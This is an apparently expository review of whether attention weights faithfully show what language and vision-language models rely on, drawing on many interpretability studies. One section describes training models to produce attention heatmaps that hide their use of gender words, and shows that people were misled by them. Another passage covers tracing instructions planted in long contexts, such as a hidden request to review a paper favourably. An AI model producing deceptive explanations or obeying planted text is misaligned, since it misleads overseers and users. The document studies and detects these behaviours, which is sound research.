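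They then trained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied between runs. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable. For the film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable.

Next, they tested whether the weights were useful to another model. This model processed each word without its context and combined the words using fixed weights. On IMDb reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights taken from the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's weights also did better than equal weights and self-learned weights on the other three tasks.

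Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On all four tasks, they found adversaries that were about as accurate as the original despite having very different weights. These weights were usually less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. The context-free model did poorly when it used them, and its score on IMDb fell to 0.700. The exception was the anaemia notes, where the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's.

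The objection about equal weights clearly succeeds. The lowest correlation that Jain and Wallace reported, 0.05, came from the hockey and baseball posts, where the model hardly needed attention. The objection about detached weights succeeds against the claim that the alternatives are equally good explanations, since the model didn't compute them. But it doesn't undermine what Jain and Wallace found when they shuffled the weights. If the output stays the same however the weights are shuffled, it didn't depend much on where they were, even if the model would never have produced those weights itself.

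The argument that explanations need not be unique is convincing for a review that says both "superb" and "wonderful", since either word is a reason to call it positive. It is less convincing for "waste" and "was", because "was" is not a reason to call a review negative. The model probably gave the same output for either word because the hidden state at "was" already contained the negative sentiment.

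The test with the context-free model shows that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, but it doesn't show which words the BiLSTM used. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversarial models should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a model's decision.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, got around the objection about detached weights by training models to produce misleading weights themselves. They chose tasks in which certain words were needed for high accuracy, such as pronouns in a task where the pronouns determine the correct label. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

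$$-\lambda \log(1 - w)$$

Here $w$ is the total attention weight on the listed words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 2.3 if the listed words get 90% of the weight and about 0.01 if they get 1%.

One of the models was BERT, which classifies a text from the last hidden state of a marker at the start. The researchers blocked attention between the listed words and all other words, so that information about the listed words couldn't reach the marker through the other words. They then penalised the marker's attention to the listed words in the head where that attention was highest.

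| Task | Accuracy without the listed words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary weight on them | Accuracy after the penalty | Weight after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician (gender words) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% | under 0.0001% |
| Film review with an unrelated sentence added (the review) | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.2% | under 0.001% |
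| Admission from reference letters (rank and percentile) | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 75.9% | under 0.01% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the weight on the listed words with little or no loss of accuracy. Since accuracy drops when those words are missing, the models must still have been using them. In other cases, the penalty reduced performance more. A BiLSTM's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and an English–German translation model's quality score fell from 24.4 to 20.6 under the heavier penalty.

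Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the models still used information from the pronouns despite the penalty. In the BiLSTM, this information had moved to neighbouring positions. When the researchers set the remaining weights on the pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of genders correctly. The accuracy of a simpler model with no encoder fell to about 50% in the same test, so that model still depended on the pronouns' own vectors. These vectors had become much longer during training, which compensated for the tiny weights.

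The researchers also showed heatmaps from the surgeon-or-physician models to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary weights and none when they saw manipulated weights, though the models were equally accurate and all relied on gender. They rated the manipulated heatmaps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The students agreed almost perfectly, but three people are too few to estimate how often others would be fooled.

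These experiments show that a low attention weight doesn't rule out that a model uses a word if its developer had a reason to hide that use, but they don't show that ordinary training hides it. Before the penalty, the BiLSTM put 97% of its attention weight on the pronouns in the gender task, so a heatmap would have highlighted the right words.

### Averaged weights in language models

Researchers usually average attention weights over all heads and layers to get a single heatmap from a modern language model. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that, in earlier work, this averaging identified the influential parts of a context for some models but was very inaccurate for others.

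Average attention weights can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a model is told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, not a direct indicator of what the model uses. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads could have differed between failures and successes.

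A later study by Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, compares attention with leave-one-out scores more directly. They wanted to improve the reasoning of four language models by suppressing words in the prompt that misled the models. To suppress a word, they set its keys and values in the cache to zero and had the model answer again.

They tried several ways to choose which words to suppress. In one, they took the 5% of prompt tokens that received the most attention from the model's first answer. In another, they deleted each word of the prompt in turn, measured how much the probability of the first answer changed, and suppressed the word with the largest change. In their own method, they ranked the words by this change, asked the model whether its answer depended on them, and suppressed the highest-ranked word for which the reply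 was no. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| What the researchers suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B, GSM8K | Qwen-3.5-4B, AQUA-RAT | Gemma-3-12B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-12B, AQUA-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 69.7% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| The 5% of tokens with the most attention | 72.6% | 68.9% | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| The word with the highest leave-one-out score | 44.2% | 60.6% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
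| The highest-scoring word the model called irrelevant | 81.2% | 73.2% | 87.8% | 67.3% |

Suppressing one word chosen by leave-one-out lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by 28 percentage points, while suppressing the most-attended 5% of tokens barely changed it. Jiang and colleagues think that word was often a number or something else needed to solve the problem. Attention was therefore a poor way to find the most important words in these two models.

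The other two models complicate this. Suppressing the most-attended tokens lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.6% to 76.1%, while suppressing the least-attended 5% left it at 91.7%. Averaged over five benchmarks, suppressing the most-attended tokens lowered accuracy in all four models, by between 0.7 and 10.6 points. The researchers conclude that many highly attended tokens are necessary. They also found that words whose removal changes the model's next word receive 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention. A high weight is therefore some evidence that a model uses a word, but it doesn't show whether the word helps or harms the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues also note in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that a highly weighted feature can suppress a prediction instead of supporting it.

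Accuracy is also a crude measure of whether a model used a word. Suppressing a word can correct some answers and spoil others, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. When Jiang and colleagues applied their own method to GSM8K, the final answer changed on 23% of the questions where they intervened. The comparison also somewhat favours leave-one-out, because that method selects words by measuring the effect of removing them.

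### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that averaging fails because it treats all heads alike. They illustrated this with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head attended to the three field goal distances in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

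Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}$$

where $A_{\ell h}$ is the attention that the answer pays to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient for that head. Suppose one head puts 0.50 of its weight on "Lyon" and 0.10 on "Marta", and another puts 0.05 on "Lyon" and 0.80 on "Marta". A plain average gives "Marta" the higher score, by 0.45 to 0.275. If removing words shows that only the first head is a good guide, the coefficients might be 1 and 0, and "Lyon" wins by 0.50 to 0.10.

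To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, blocking a different random half or so of the tokens each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how much blocking those tokens changed the probability of the model's answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

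Two tests compared AT2 with other ways of scoring sources on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the answer became. The other removed random sets of sources and checked whether sets with higher total scores had larger effects. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate linear model to every answer, which needs at least 32 removals per answer. It did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention performed quite badly.

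This is good evidence that attention weights contain much of the information needed to predict what a model uses. The predictions can still be wrong, because the method that AT2 matched is itself an approximation. It adds up one score per source, and neither method can capture interactions between sources. Another problem, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, is that attention contributes to the model's whole set of predictions. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, although it outputs only one.

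The coefficients also worked about as well when learned from a general dataset as when learned from the task itself, so the useful heads seem fairly stable within a model, at least for tasks like these. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to images, using the attention in each head to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to a region of the picture. The method learns only from cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones people want explained.

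Selecting tokens can help, as selecting heads can. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) trace harmful outputs back to text that an attacker has planted in a long context, such as a hidden instruction to review a paper favourably. They found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and that including the others in the average mostly adds noise. They therefore average attention over only the tokens that receive the most in each passage. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, these tokens would differ from the first-token sink, which comes too early to collect any.

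Repetition causes another problem because attention weights are relative, so each further copy of a planted text lowers the weight on the others. AttnTrace deals with this by averaging the scores over random subsets of the passages, since each subset is likely to contain fewer copies.

On one question-answering dataset, 95% of the passages that AttnTrace identified had been planted, and it identified 95% of all the planted passages. The best earlier method, which perturbs the context and measures how the output changes, scored 80% on both measures and took over 100 seconds per answer, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Wang and colleagues checked the identified passages against a record of what they had planted, rather than against the effect of removing each passage, so these figures don't show how closely AttnTrace's scores match ablation. But the passages were planted to cause the output,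 so checking against them is a reasonable substitute.

AT2 did less well in tests by Wang and colleagues, who suggest that the important heads may vary between tasks. This seems to conflict with what Cohen-Wang and colleagues found, but the tests differ a good deal. Wang and colleagues planted several texts that push the model towards the same output, and coefficients for the heads can't correct for attention weight being split among those texts.

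Agreement with people's judgement differs from agreement with ablation. *Learning to Explain* (2026) presents ExpNet, a small network that predicts which words are important from BERT's attention weights. It learns from words that people marked as the reasons for an answer, so its success would show that attention can help to produce plausible explanations, but not that attention shows what BERT used. The gap between plausible and faithful explanations may be large, since *ICE* (2026) reports practically no correlation between how faithful explanations are and how plausible people find them (absolute value below 0.04).

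Raw averages and calibrated scores can therefore support different conclusions even though they start from the same weights. An average counts idle heads as much as active ones, while AT2 is trained on removals that show which heads' weights correspond to an effect on the output. A coefficient for a whole head still can't show that one token in it has a longer value vector than another, as contribution weights can. Calibration also doesn't require a general rule about attention, so finding that a head is a good guide in one model is no evidence about the corresponding head in another. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) presents a simpler method that needs no training on removals. The method looks for tokens that receive strong attention consistently across layers, and the paper reports that it beats attention rollout and is about as faithful as more complex methods.

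### Problems with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) treats leave-one-out scores as a benchmark for other methods because these scores measure an input's effect directly, whatever the model's internal design. But Jain and Wallace warned that neither leave-one-out scores nor gradients are the ground truth.

Deletion tests can miss a passage's influence when the text is redundant. Suppose a text mentions twice that Marta's car is in Lyon, and either mention is enough for the model to answer correctly. Deleting either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both score zero even if the model used both. *GIM* (2025) describes a related effect inside attention heads, which it calls self-repair. When several heavily weighted positions hold similar information, removing one has little effect because softmax gives more weight to the others.

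Removing random sets of inputs, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, reduces this problem. If each mention has a 50% chance of removal, the model always gives the answer when the first mention is present and gives it half the time when the first mention is absent. Both mentions therefore get a score of 0.5 instead of zero.

A word can also influence a model's output without being relevant to it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, deleting the word "and" lowered the probability of the model's next word, "complete", from 14.4% to 8.5%, making "significant" the most likely word instead. The word "and" affected the output, but it wasn't evidence for anything. Deletion also changes the grammar and shifts the later words, which may account for part of the effect.

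The result can depend on how researchers remove a word, so *ICE* recommends comparing scores across several methods. The choice of method mattered little in Jiang and colleagues' study. When they ranked words by zeroing their cache entries instead of deleting them, their procedure selected the same word for more than 90% of questions.

Given these problems, attention and leave-one-out can disagree because leave-one-out is wrong. In a review full of negative words, attention may correctly give weight to several of them while each has a leave-one-out score near zero. This could explain some of the weakness of the correlations that Jain and Wallace found in BiLSTMs, but probably not most of it, because their simple encoder's attention weights agreed much better with leave-one-out on the same repetitive reviews.

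## Studies of models that attend to the right evidence and answer wrongly

A model can attend to the right part of its input and still answer wrongly, much as 12 radiologists looked directly at the gorilla and did not report it. Most research on this concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers disagree about whether such a model encoded the evidence but failed to use it, or never encoded it.

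### Attention to the evidence in a picture

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models attend to the evidence when they get a question wrong. The questions were about text in photographs, documents, receipts and infographics. People had drawn a box around the part of each image that contained the answer. For a question about the total on a receipt, the box would surround that number.

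For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all heads. They then scored each group of tokens by dividing its average weight by the average weight on all tokens in the input. A score of 0.6 means tokens in the group get, on average, 60% as much attention as the average token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, image tokens scored lower than text tokens throughout the network, but they scored higher in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones.

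Liu and colleagues then found that, in the deeper layers of six models, image tokens inside the boxes received more attention than those outside, even on questions the models got wrong. In one such case, the model's answer linked the brand name "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in training text. The researchers conclude that models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it.

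A high attention weight on an image patch doesn't show what the patch's value vector contains, so treating attention to a region as proof of perceiving it assumes the point in dispute. Suppose the total on a receipt is 38.50 and the model answers 33.50. The vectors at that spot may have encoded an 8 that later layers failed to use, or they may never have distinguished an 8 from a 3. The attention heatmap could highlight the total in either case.

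The comparison also uses averages, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were given while the model attended to the right place. Attention matches the boxes better in some layers than in others. In the four best of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, a random patch inside a box received more attention than a random patch outside it about 80% of the time, compared with an average of 65% across all layers.

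A sharply focused heatmap is no better as a guide to whether the answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured the concentration of attention in two ways and found correlations with correctness of 0.001 and −0.012 over 3,090 questions. Probes on the hidden states predicted correctness much better. Yet hiding the most-attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another, so the models depended on what they attended to. The near-zero correlations don't contradict what Liu and colleagues found about location, because sharp attention can fall in the wrong place.

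### What the gains from highlighting show

Liu and colleagues also used attention to improve the answers. They averaged the weights from the layers that best matched the boxes, smoothed the result into a map, and darkened the less-attended parts of the image to as little as half their brightness. They then asked the model again with the altered image. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly, averaged over the four sets of questions.

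| Model | Ordinary image | Told to focus on the evidence | Highlighted image | Whose attention set the highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5 | 38.8 | 49.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4 | 50.2 | 54.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 | 73.9 | 78.4 | Its own |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 | 69.0 | 75.8 | Its own |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.6 | 56.0 | 61.2 | Its own |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.3 | 70.2 | 75.3 | Its own |
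| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 79.2 | 83.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3 | 78.8 | 82.9 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

Highlighting raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 points. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but this can't show that the model had found the evidence itself, because its highlights came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's highlights for all the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models because they ran out of memory extracting those models' attention weights. The four models with their own highlights gained about 5.5 points on average, so the method doesn't depend on using another model's attention weights.

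Even those gains don't show that the models had read the evidence the first time. A model computes new patch vectors from the darkened image, and a figure that was unreadable before may become readable with less clutter around it. The prompt also changed, with an added instruction to use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. That instruction, which was missing from the prompt in the third column, may have raised scores because exact-match scoring rewards copying. Similarly, a person who misread a receipt might get the total right after a friend circled it, whatever they had taken in at first glance. The gains are good evidence for the weaker conclusion that attention maps show roughly where the answer is.

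### Familiar answers to altered pictures

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, edited pictures of well-known things so that the familiar answer became wrong. For example, they added a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed single pieces from chessboards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, the models averaged 17% accuracy and gave the familiar answer 76% of the time. They counted the legs of altered animals correctly only 2% of the time. GPT-5, released later, reached 31% accuracy overall.

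The researchers made attention maps for a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When shown an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, the model attended strongly to all five in its last layer but answered "4". The maps for altered flags and three-legged animals looked similar. These are a few examples from one layer of one model. The maps show the attention of the answer token. If that means the weights at the position of "4" itself, the model computed them after it had chosen "4".

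A model can also attend to every ring without counting them. A head's weights add up to 1, so if five rings had identical value vectors and shared the weight equally, the head would output that same vector, just as it would with four rings. Real patches differ in position, and other heads can help keep track of number, so models can count. But a heatmap with five bright rings doesn't show that this model computed "five" anywhere.

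### Missing detail or overriding expectations

The familiar answers have at least two possible explanations. The patch vectors may lack the detail that the question requires, or expectations from training may override that detail.

Vo and colleagues tested the first explanation on a small version of the model LLaVA-OneVision. They trained probes on the model's internal vectors to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and drawings of four rectangles from drawings of five. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

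| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the output of the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The model answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals, although the probes could usually detect that there were five. Missing detail is therefore a poor explanation for this model's errors. An image generator had added the fifth legs, so the probes may have partly detected traces of editing, but that can't explain the result for rectangles.

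Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. But drawings of rectangles have no familiar number, and the model still did far worse on them than the probes did, so memorised knowledge probably doesn't explain all of its failure. The probes also used vectors averaged over positions, so the model may have stored the count at the image positions without passing it on to the position where it produces its answer.

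Experiments that change the words and leave the picture alone give better evidence for the role of expectations. Vo and colleagues named the subject in the question, for example by writing "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle". On the altered chessboards, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 44% to 16% and its rate of familiar answers rose from 54% to 84%, although the pictures contained as much detail as before. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) used separate questions to check whether five models had perceived the relevant evidence. Even when a model passed every check, its final answers were less accurate if the wording very strongly favoured a particular completion, and rewording the text could change the answer. Check questions test perception more directly than a heatmap does, though a model that answers them correctly may still process the image differently when it gets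 the main question.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested both explanations in eleven open models. They used pictures that contradicted a model's likely expectation, for example a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured the strength of each expectation by asking the question without the picture, and they varied the visible detail by adding blur or noise. Models gave the pictured answer less often when the image was degraded and when the expectation was stronger. Both effects were reliable in ten of the eleven models. Degrading the image had the same effect in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

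Missing detail and expectations therefore both contribute to wrong answers, but together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases in the open models.

Vankadaru and DuTell also edited the unexpected object itself. Restoring only the object in heavily blurred images raised the share of pictured answers by 10 to 35 points. In clear images, sharpening the object didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object lowered the share in eight of nine models. Making evidence more visible seems to help only when it was hard to see. If that also holds for documents and receipts, the gains Liu and colleagues got from highlighting may come mostly from text the models had read poorly, rather than text they had read but not used. This is only a suggestion, because the tasks and edits are quite different.

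Information about an unexpected object reaches the position where the model answers, usually between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. This is about the same depth as for an expected object. Vankadaru and DuTell strengthened the attention heads that write information about the unexpected object into the answer, but this corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had given the expected answer instead of the one the picture showed.

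*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) provides stronger support for overriding. It reports that removing certain heads changed 68% to 96% of expectation-based answers in five models, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of picture-based ones. The two kinds of answer came from different prompts for the same image, so the expectation-based answers may not have been the kind of mistake Vo and colleagues studied.

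### Documents that contradict the picture

A model can also go wrong because its prompt contains false text. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models photographs with a short document, and asked questions such as which animal was in the photograph. With an accurate document, the models were right 92.5% to 94.2% of the time. When the document named something else, such as a different animal, the models replaced 35% to 71% of their correct answers with its claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model tested on fewer questions, replaced 34%.

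Many of these errors can't be due to missing detail in the image. Accuracy rose by 19 to 44 points when Basavaraj and Chandel replaced the open models' answers with the ones those models gave without any document.

The researchers also measured the visual share of attention, which is the proportion of the last prompt position's attention to the image and the text that follows the image that goes to image tokens. Models tended to follow the false text when this share was low. In random pairs of one case where the model followed the text and one where it followed the image, the first had the lower visual share 69% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

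But a false document didn't generally draw attention away from the image. In three of the four models, the visual share in the last third of the layers was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with a false document than with an accurate one for the same photograph. These models still often followed the false text. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compares different questions rather than two versions of the same question. An unclear photograph, for instance, might receive a low visual share and also make the model rely more on the text. Basavaraj and Chandel draw no causal conclusion from the attention weights.

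They measured something different from Liu and colleagues, who compared parts of an image with one another. A model could give the right patches more weight than the rest of the image while giving the image as a whole too little weight relative to the text.

A model that repeats a false claim may be biased toward that answer rather than following the text. To test this, the researchers built 816 pairs of cases. For example, one case had a photograph of a dog with a document about a cat, and the other had a photograph of a cat with a document about a dog. A model that answered "cat" both times was biased toward "cat". Depending on the model, this kind of bias accounted for 28% to 41% of the pairs, and the model followed the text in both cases in 15% to 56%. For LLaVA-1.6, both figures were 41%.

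### A memory test with letters

Models can also attend to the right item and still answer wrongly in tasks without pictures. In the n-back test, which psychologists use to study working memory, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Hu and Lewis gave this test to language models in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024). They also had each model name the earlier letter so they could check which one it had retrieved.

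The researchers measured how much attention each head in four models gave to the correct earlier letter, averaged over a sequence of letters. For each model, the table shows the highest average for any head on any sequence of the 2-back task, and how often the model named the correct letter.

| Model | Highest attention to the correct letter | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
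| Qwen 1.5 14B | 39.0% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 72.0% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.5% | 99% | 93% |

Within each model family, the model that attended more to the correct letter answered more accurately, but attention predicts accuracy poorly across families. Llama 3.1 70B was almost always right, although none of its heads gave the correct letter more than 8.5% of their attention. In Qwen 1.5 14B, one head gave the correct letter 39% of its attention, yet the model was almost always wrong.

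Hu and Lewis say they are puzzled by the difference between the families. Llama may combine small contributions from many heads, or its value vectors may be long enough to make up for small weights. It may also retrieve the letter from elsewhere, since each letter appears once when the user presents it and again in the model's reply. Taking the maximum over single heads could miss all of these.

Every model was perfect on the 1-back version of the task, but Qwen 1.5 14B seems to have misunderstood the 2-back version. When Hu and Lewis gave it instructions and a worked example, it kept naming the letter one step back. In a separate test, it failed to give two correct responses in a row over ten short practice sequences with corrections. Even the weakest models improved considerably when they had to write out the most recent letters in order before answering, so the earlier letters were evidently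 still available to them.

### Selection, insufficient evidence and forgetting

According to Wolfe and colleagues, people miss things that they never select or that they drop before gathering enough evidence. Of the human failures, gathering too little evidence has the best-supported parallel in models. Vo and colleagues showed their pictures of altered animals to 78 people for different lengths of time. People who saw a picture for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the familiar number 34% of the time. People who saw it for two seconds were correct 94% of the time and gave the familiar number 5% of the time. Blurring a picture has a similar effect on models, which, like people, give the familiar answer more often when the evidence is poor.

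Models resemble people in their answers, but none of these experiments shows that models have a threshold or a timer like the ones Wolfe and colleagues propose. People also rarely make the mistake after a good look, while models make it with clear pictures. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may have something like extra viewing time. Vo and colleagues found that the accuracy of these models rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, and then declined. But they did not fix the length of the reasoning, so harder questions may simply have led to longer reasoning.

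The match with selection is weaker. A low visual share looks like a failure to select the image, but Basavaraj and Chandel didn't test whether changing the weights would change the answers. An attention weight also doesn't correspond neatly to either fixation or selection. A person can fixate a gorilla without selecting it for further processing, whereas a patch with a substantial weight and a value vector of normal length has already contributed to the head's output.

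These models did not forget the evidence in the way a person might. Robbins and colleagues suggest that later views overwrite a driver's memory of a motorcycle. In a standard transformer, by contrast, the keys and values for the picture stay in the cache while the model answers, as do those for the earlier letters in the n-back test. On that test, Qwen 1.5 14B is more like a participant who has misunderstood the instructions than one who has forgotten a letter.

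## Experiments that change or discard what a model attends to

In most of the studies so far, researchers recorded a model's attention weights and compared them with its answers or with another measure of influence. A more direct test is to change what the model can attend to and see whether its answers change. Suppose a head attends to "Lyon" whenever a model answers "Lyon". The head may be supplying the answer, or an earlier layer may already have copied "Lyon" to the final position, which determines the answer and also makes the head's query match the word. The attention weights look the same in both cases, but blocking the head from reading "Lyon" should change the answer only in the first.

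For this reason, Kadem and Zheng argue that heatmaps can suggest hypotheses but researchers need interventions to test them. Interventions have problems too. Removing one of two heads that do the same job may change little, as with deleting one of two repeated statements. Setting a head's output to zero can also put later layers into a state that never arises in normal use, so some researchers replace the output with its average instead.

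Researchers can raise the attention weights on chosen tokens, which tests whether the model does better when it attends to them more. They can stop a particular position or head from attending to certain tokens, which tests whether the model needs to attend to them there. Or they can delete the tokens' keys and values from the cache, which tests whether the model needs those tokens at any later point.

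### Adding attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether models predict better when they attend more to function words, which they take to include articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. Attention fades quickly with distance. In GPT-2, the average weight on a token 80 positions back was 92% lower than on a token five positions back, partly because each position divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens before it. Function words are common, so they might relay context across long distances.

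The researchers added a constant to the score of every function word, in every head and layer, before the softmax step. The largest constant, 2, raised average attention to function words five tokens back by 16% to 24%. Performance did not improve significantly at any distance in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it fell by up to 5 percentage points in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, it rose by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and fell by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens, for a net effect of about zero.

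Attention rises less than one would expect from such a large constant. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so if a head gave function words 20% of its weight, the bias would raise their share to about 65%. Perhaps the heads that attend to nearby function words already gave those words most of their weight.

Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the rate at which attention fades predicts how well a model retrieves facts. They gave models four facts with made-up names and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. When the fact was 80 tokens back, GPT-2 succeeded 10% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%, although attention had faded by about the same amount in both (92% and 90%). The rate of fading didn't predict retrieval in this pair, though GPT-2 may have been too weak for the task.

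The comparison they consider strongest is less convincing. OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time at the same distance, which they say is the opposite of what fading would predict. But attention fades more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so we should expect OPT-1.3B to retrieve facts better if fading mattered. OPT-1.3B's success rate also rose from 36% to 84% as the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, while attention fell. This is better evidence for their conclusion, but it is still uncertain because moving the fact also changed the spacing between the facts.

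The models are small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and the bias results for both LLaMA models come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results are for much longer distances. The most important limit is that they used one bias for all heads. If only a few heads retrieve facts, the bias may have shifted their attention away from the relevant words and had no useful effect in the other heads. The experiment is good evidence that raising attention to a class of words in every head doesn't improve these models, but it provides little evidence about any particular head.

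### Blocking attention between positions

The best-known way of blocking attention is attention knockout. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They first ran the model normally and recorded the probability of the correct next word, "Apple". They then stopped one position, here the last, from attending to chosen positions, such as those of "Beats Music", by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity in every head of a layer.

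A researcher can block a token by setting its score to minus infinity. Softmax then gives that token a weight of zero and redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, "Lyon", "Oslo" and "parked" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Blocking "Lyon" raises the weight on "Oslo" from 0.24 to 0.73 and the weight on "parked" from 0.09 to 0.27. The hidden state at "Lyon" is unchanged, and every other position can still attend to it.

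The model then finishes running, and the researcher records the new probability of the answer. *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies the method to models that process videos, reports the relative change, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.20 counts as −60%. Blocking a single layer may have little effect, because the last position can get the same information one layer later. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and repeated the test at each depth.

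The experiment used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words ("is owned by") lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information from the other words first and from the subject afterwards.

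By the time the last position attends to the subject, the subject's hidden state contains much more than a name. Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the end of "Iron Man" into the words it most resembled, which included "Marvel" and "Stark". A high weight on a name can thus mean that a head is retrieving facts the model has added from its parameters.

The effect of a knockout depends on both its target and the layers it covers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches language when its input contains certain trigger words. Blocking access to those words in only the late layers had no effect. The effect grew as the block extended back to layer 17, by which point the model had already copied the information elsewhere. A knockout may therefore have no effect because it was applied after the information was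 copied.

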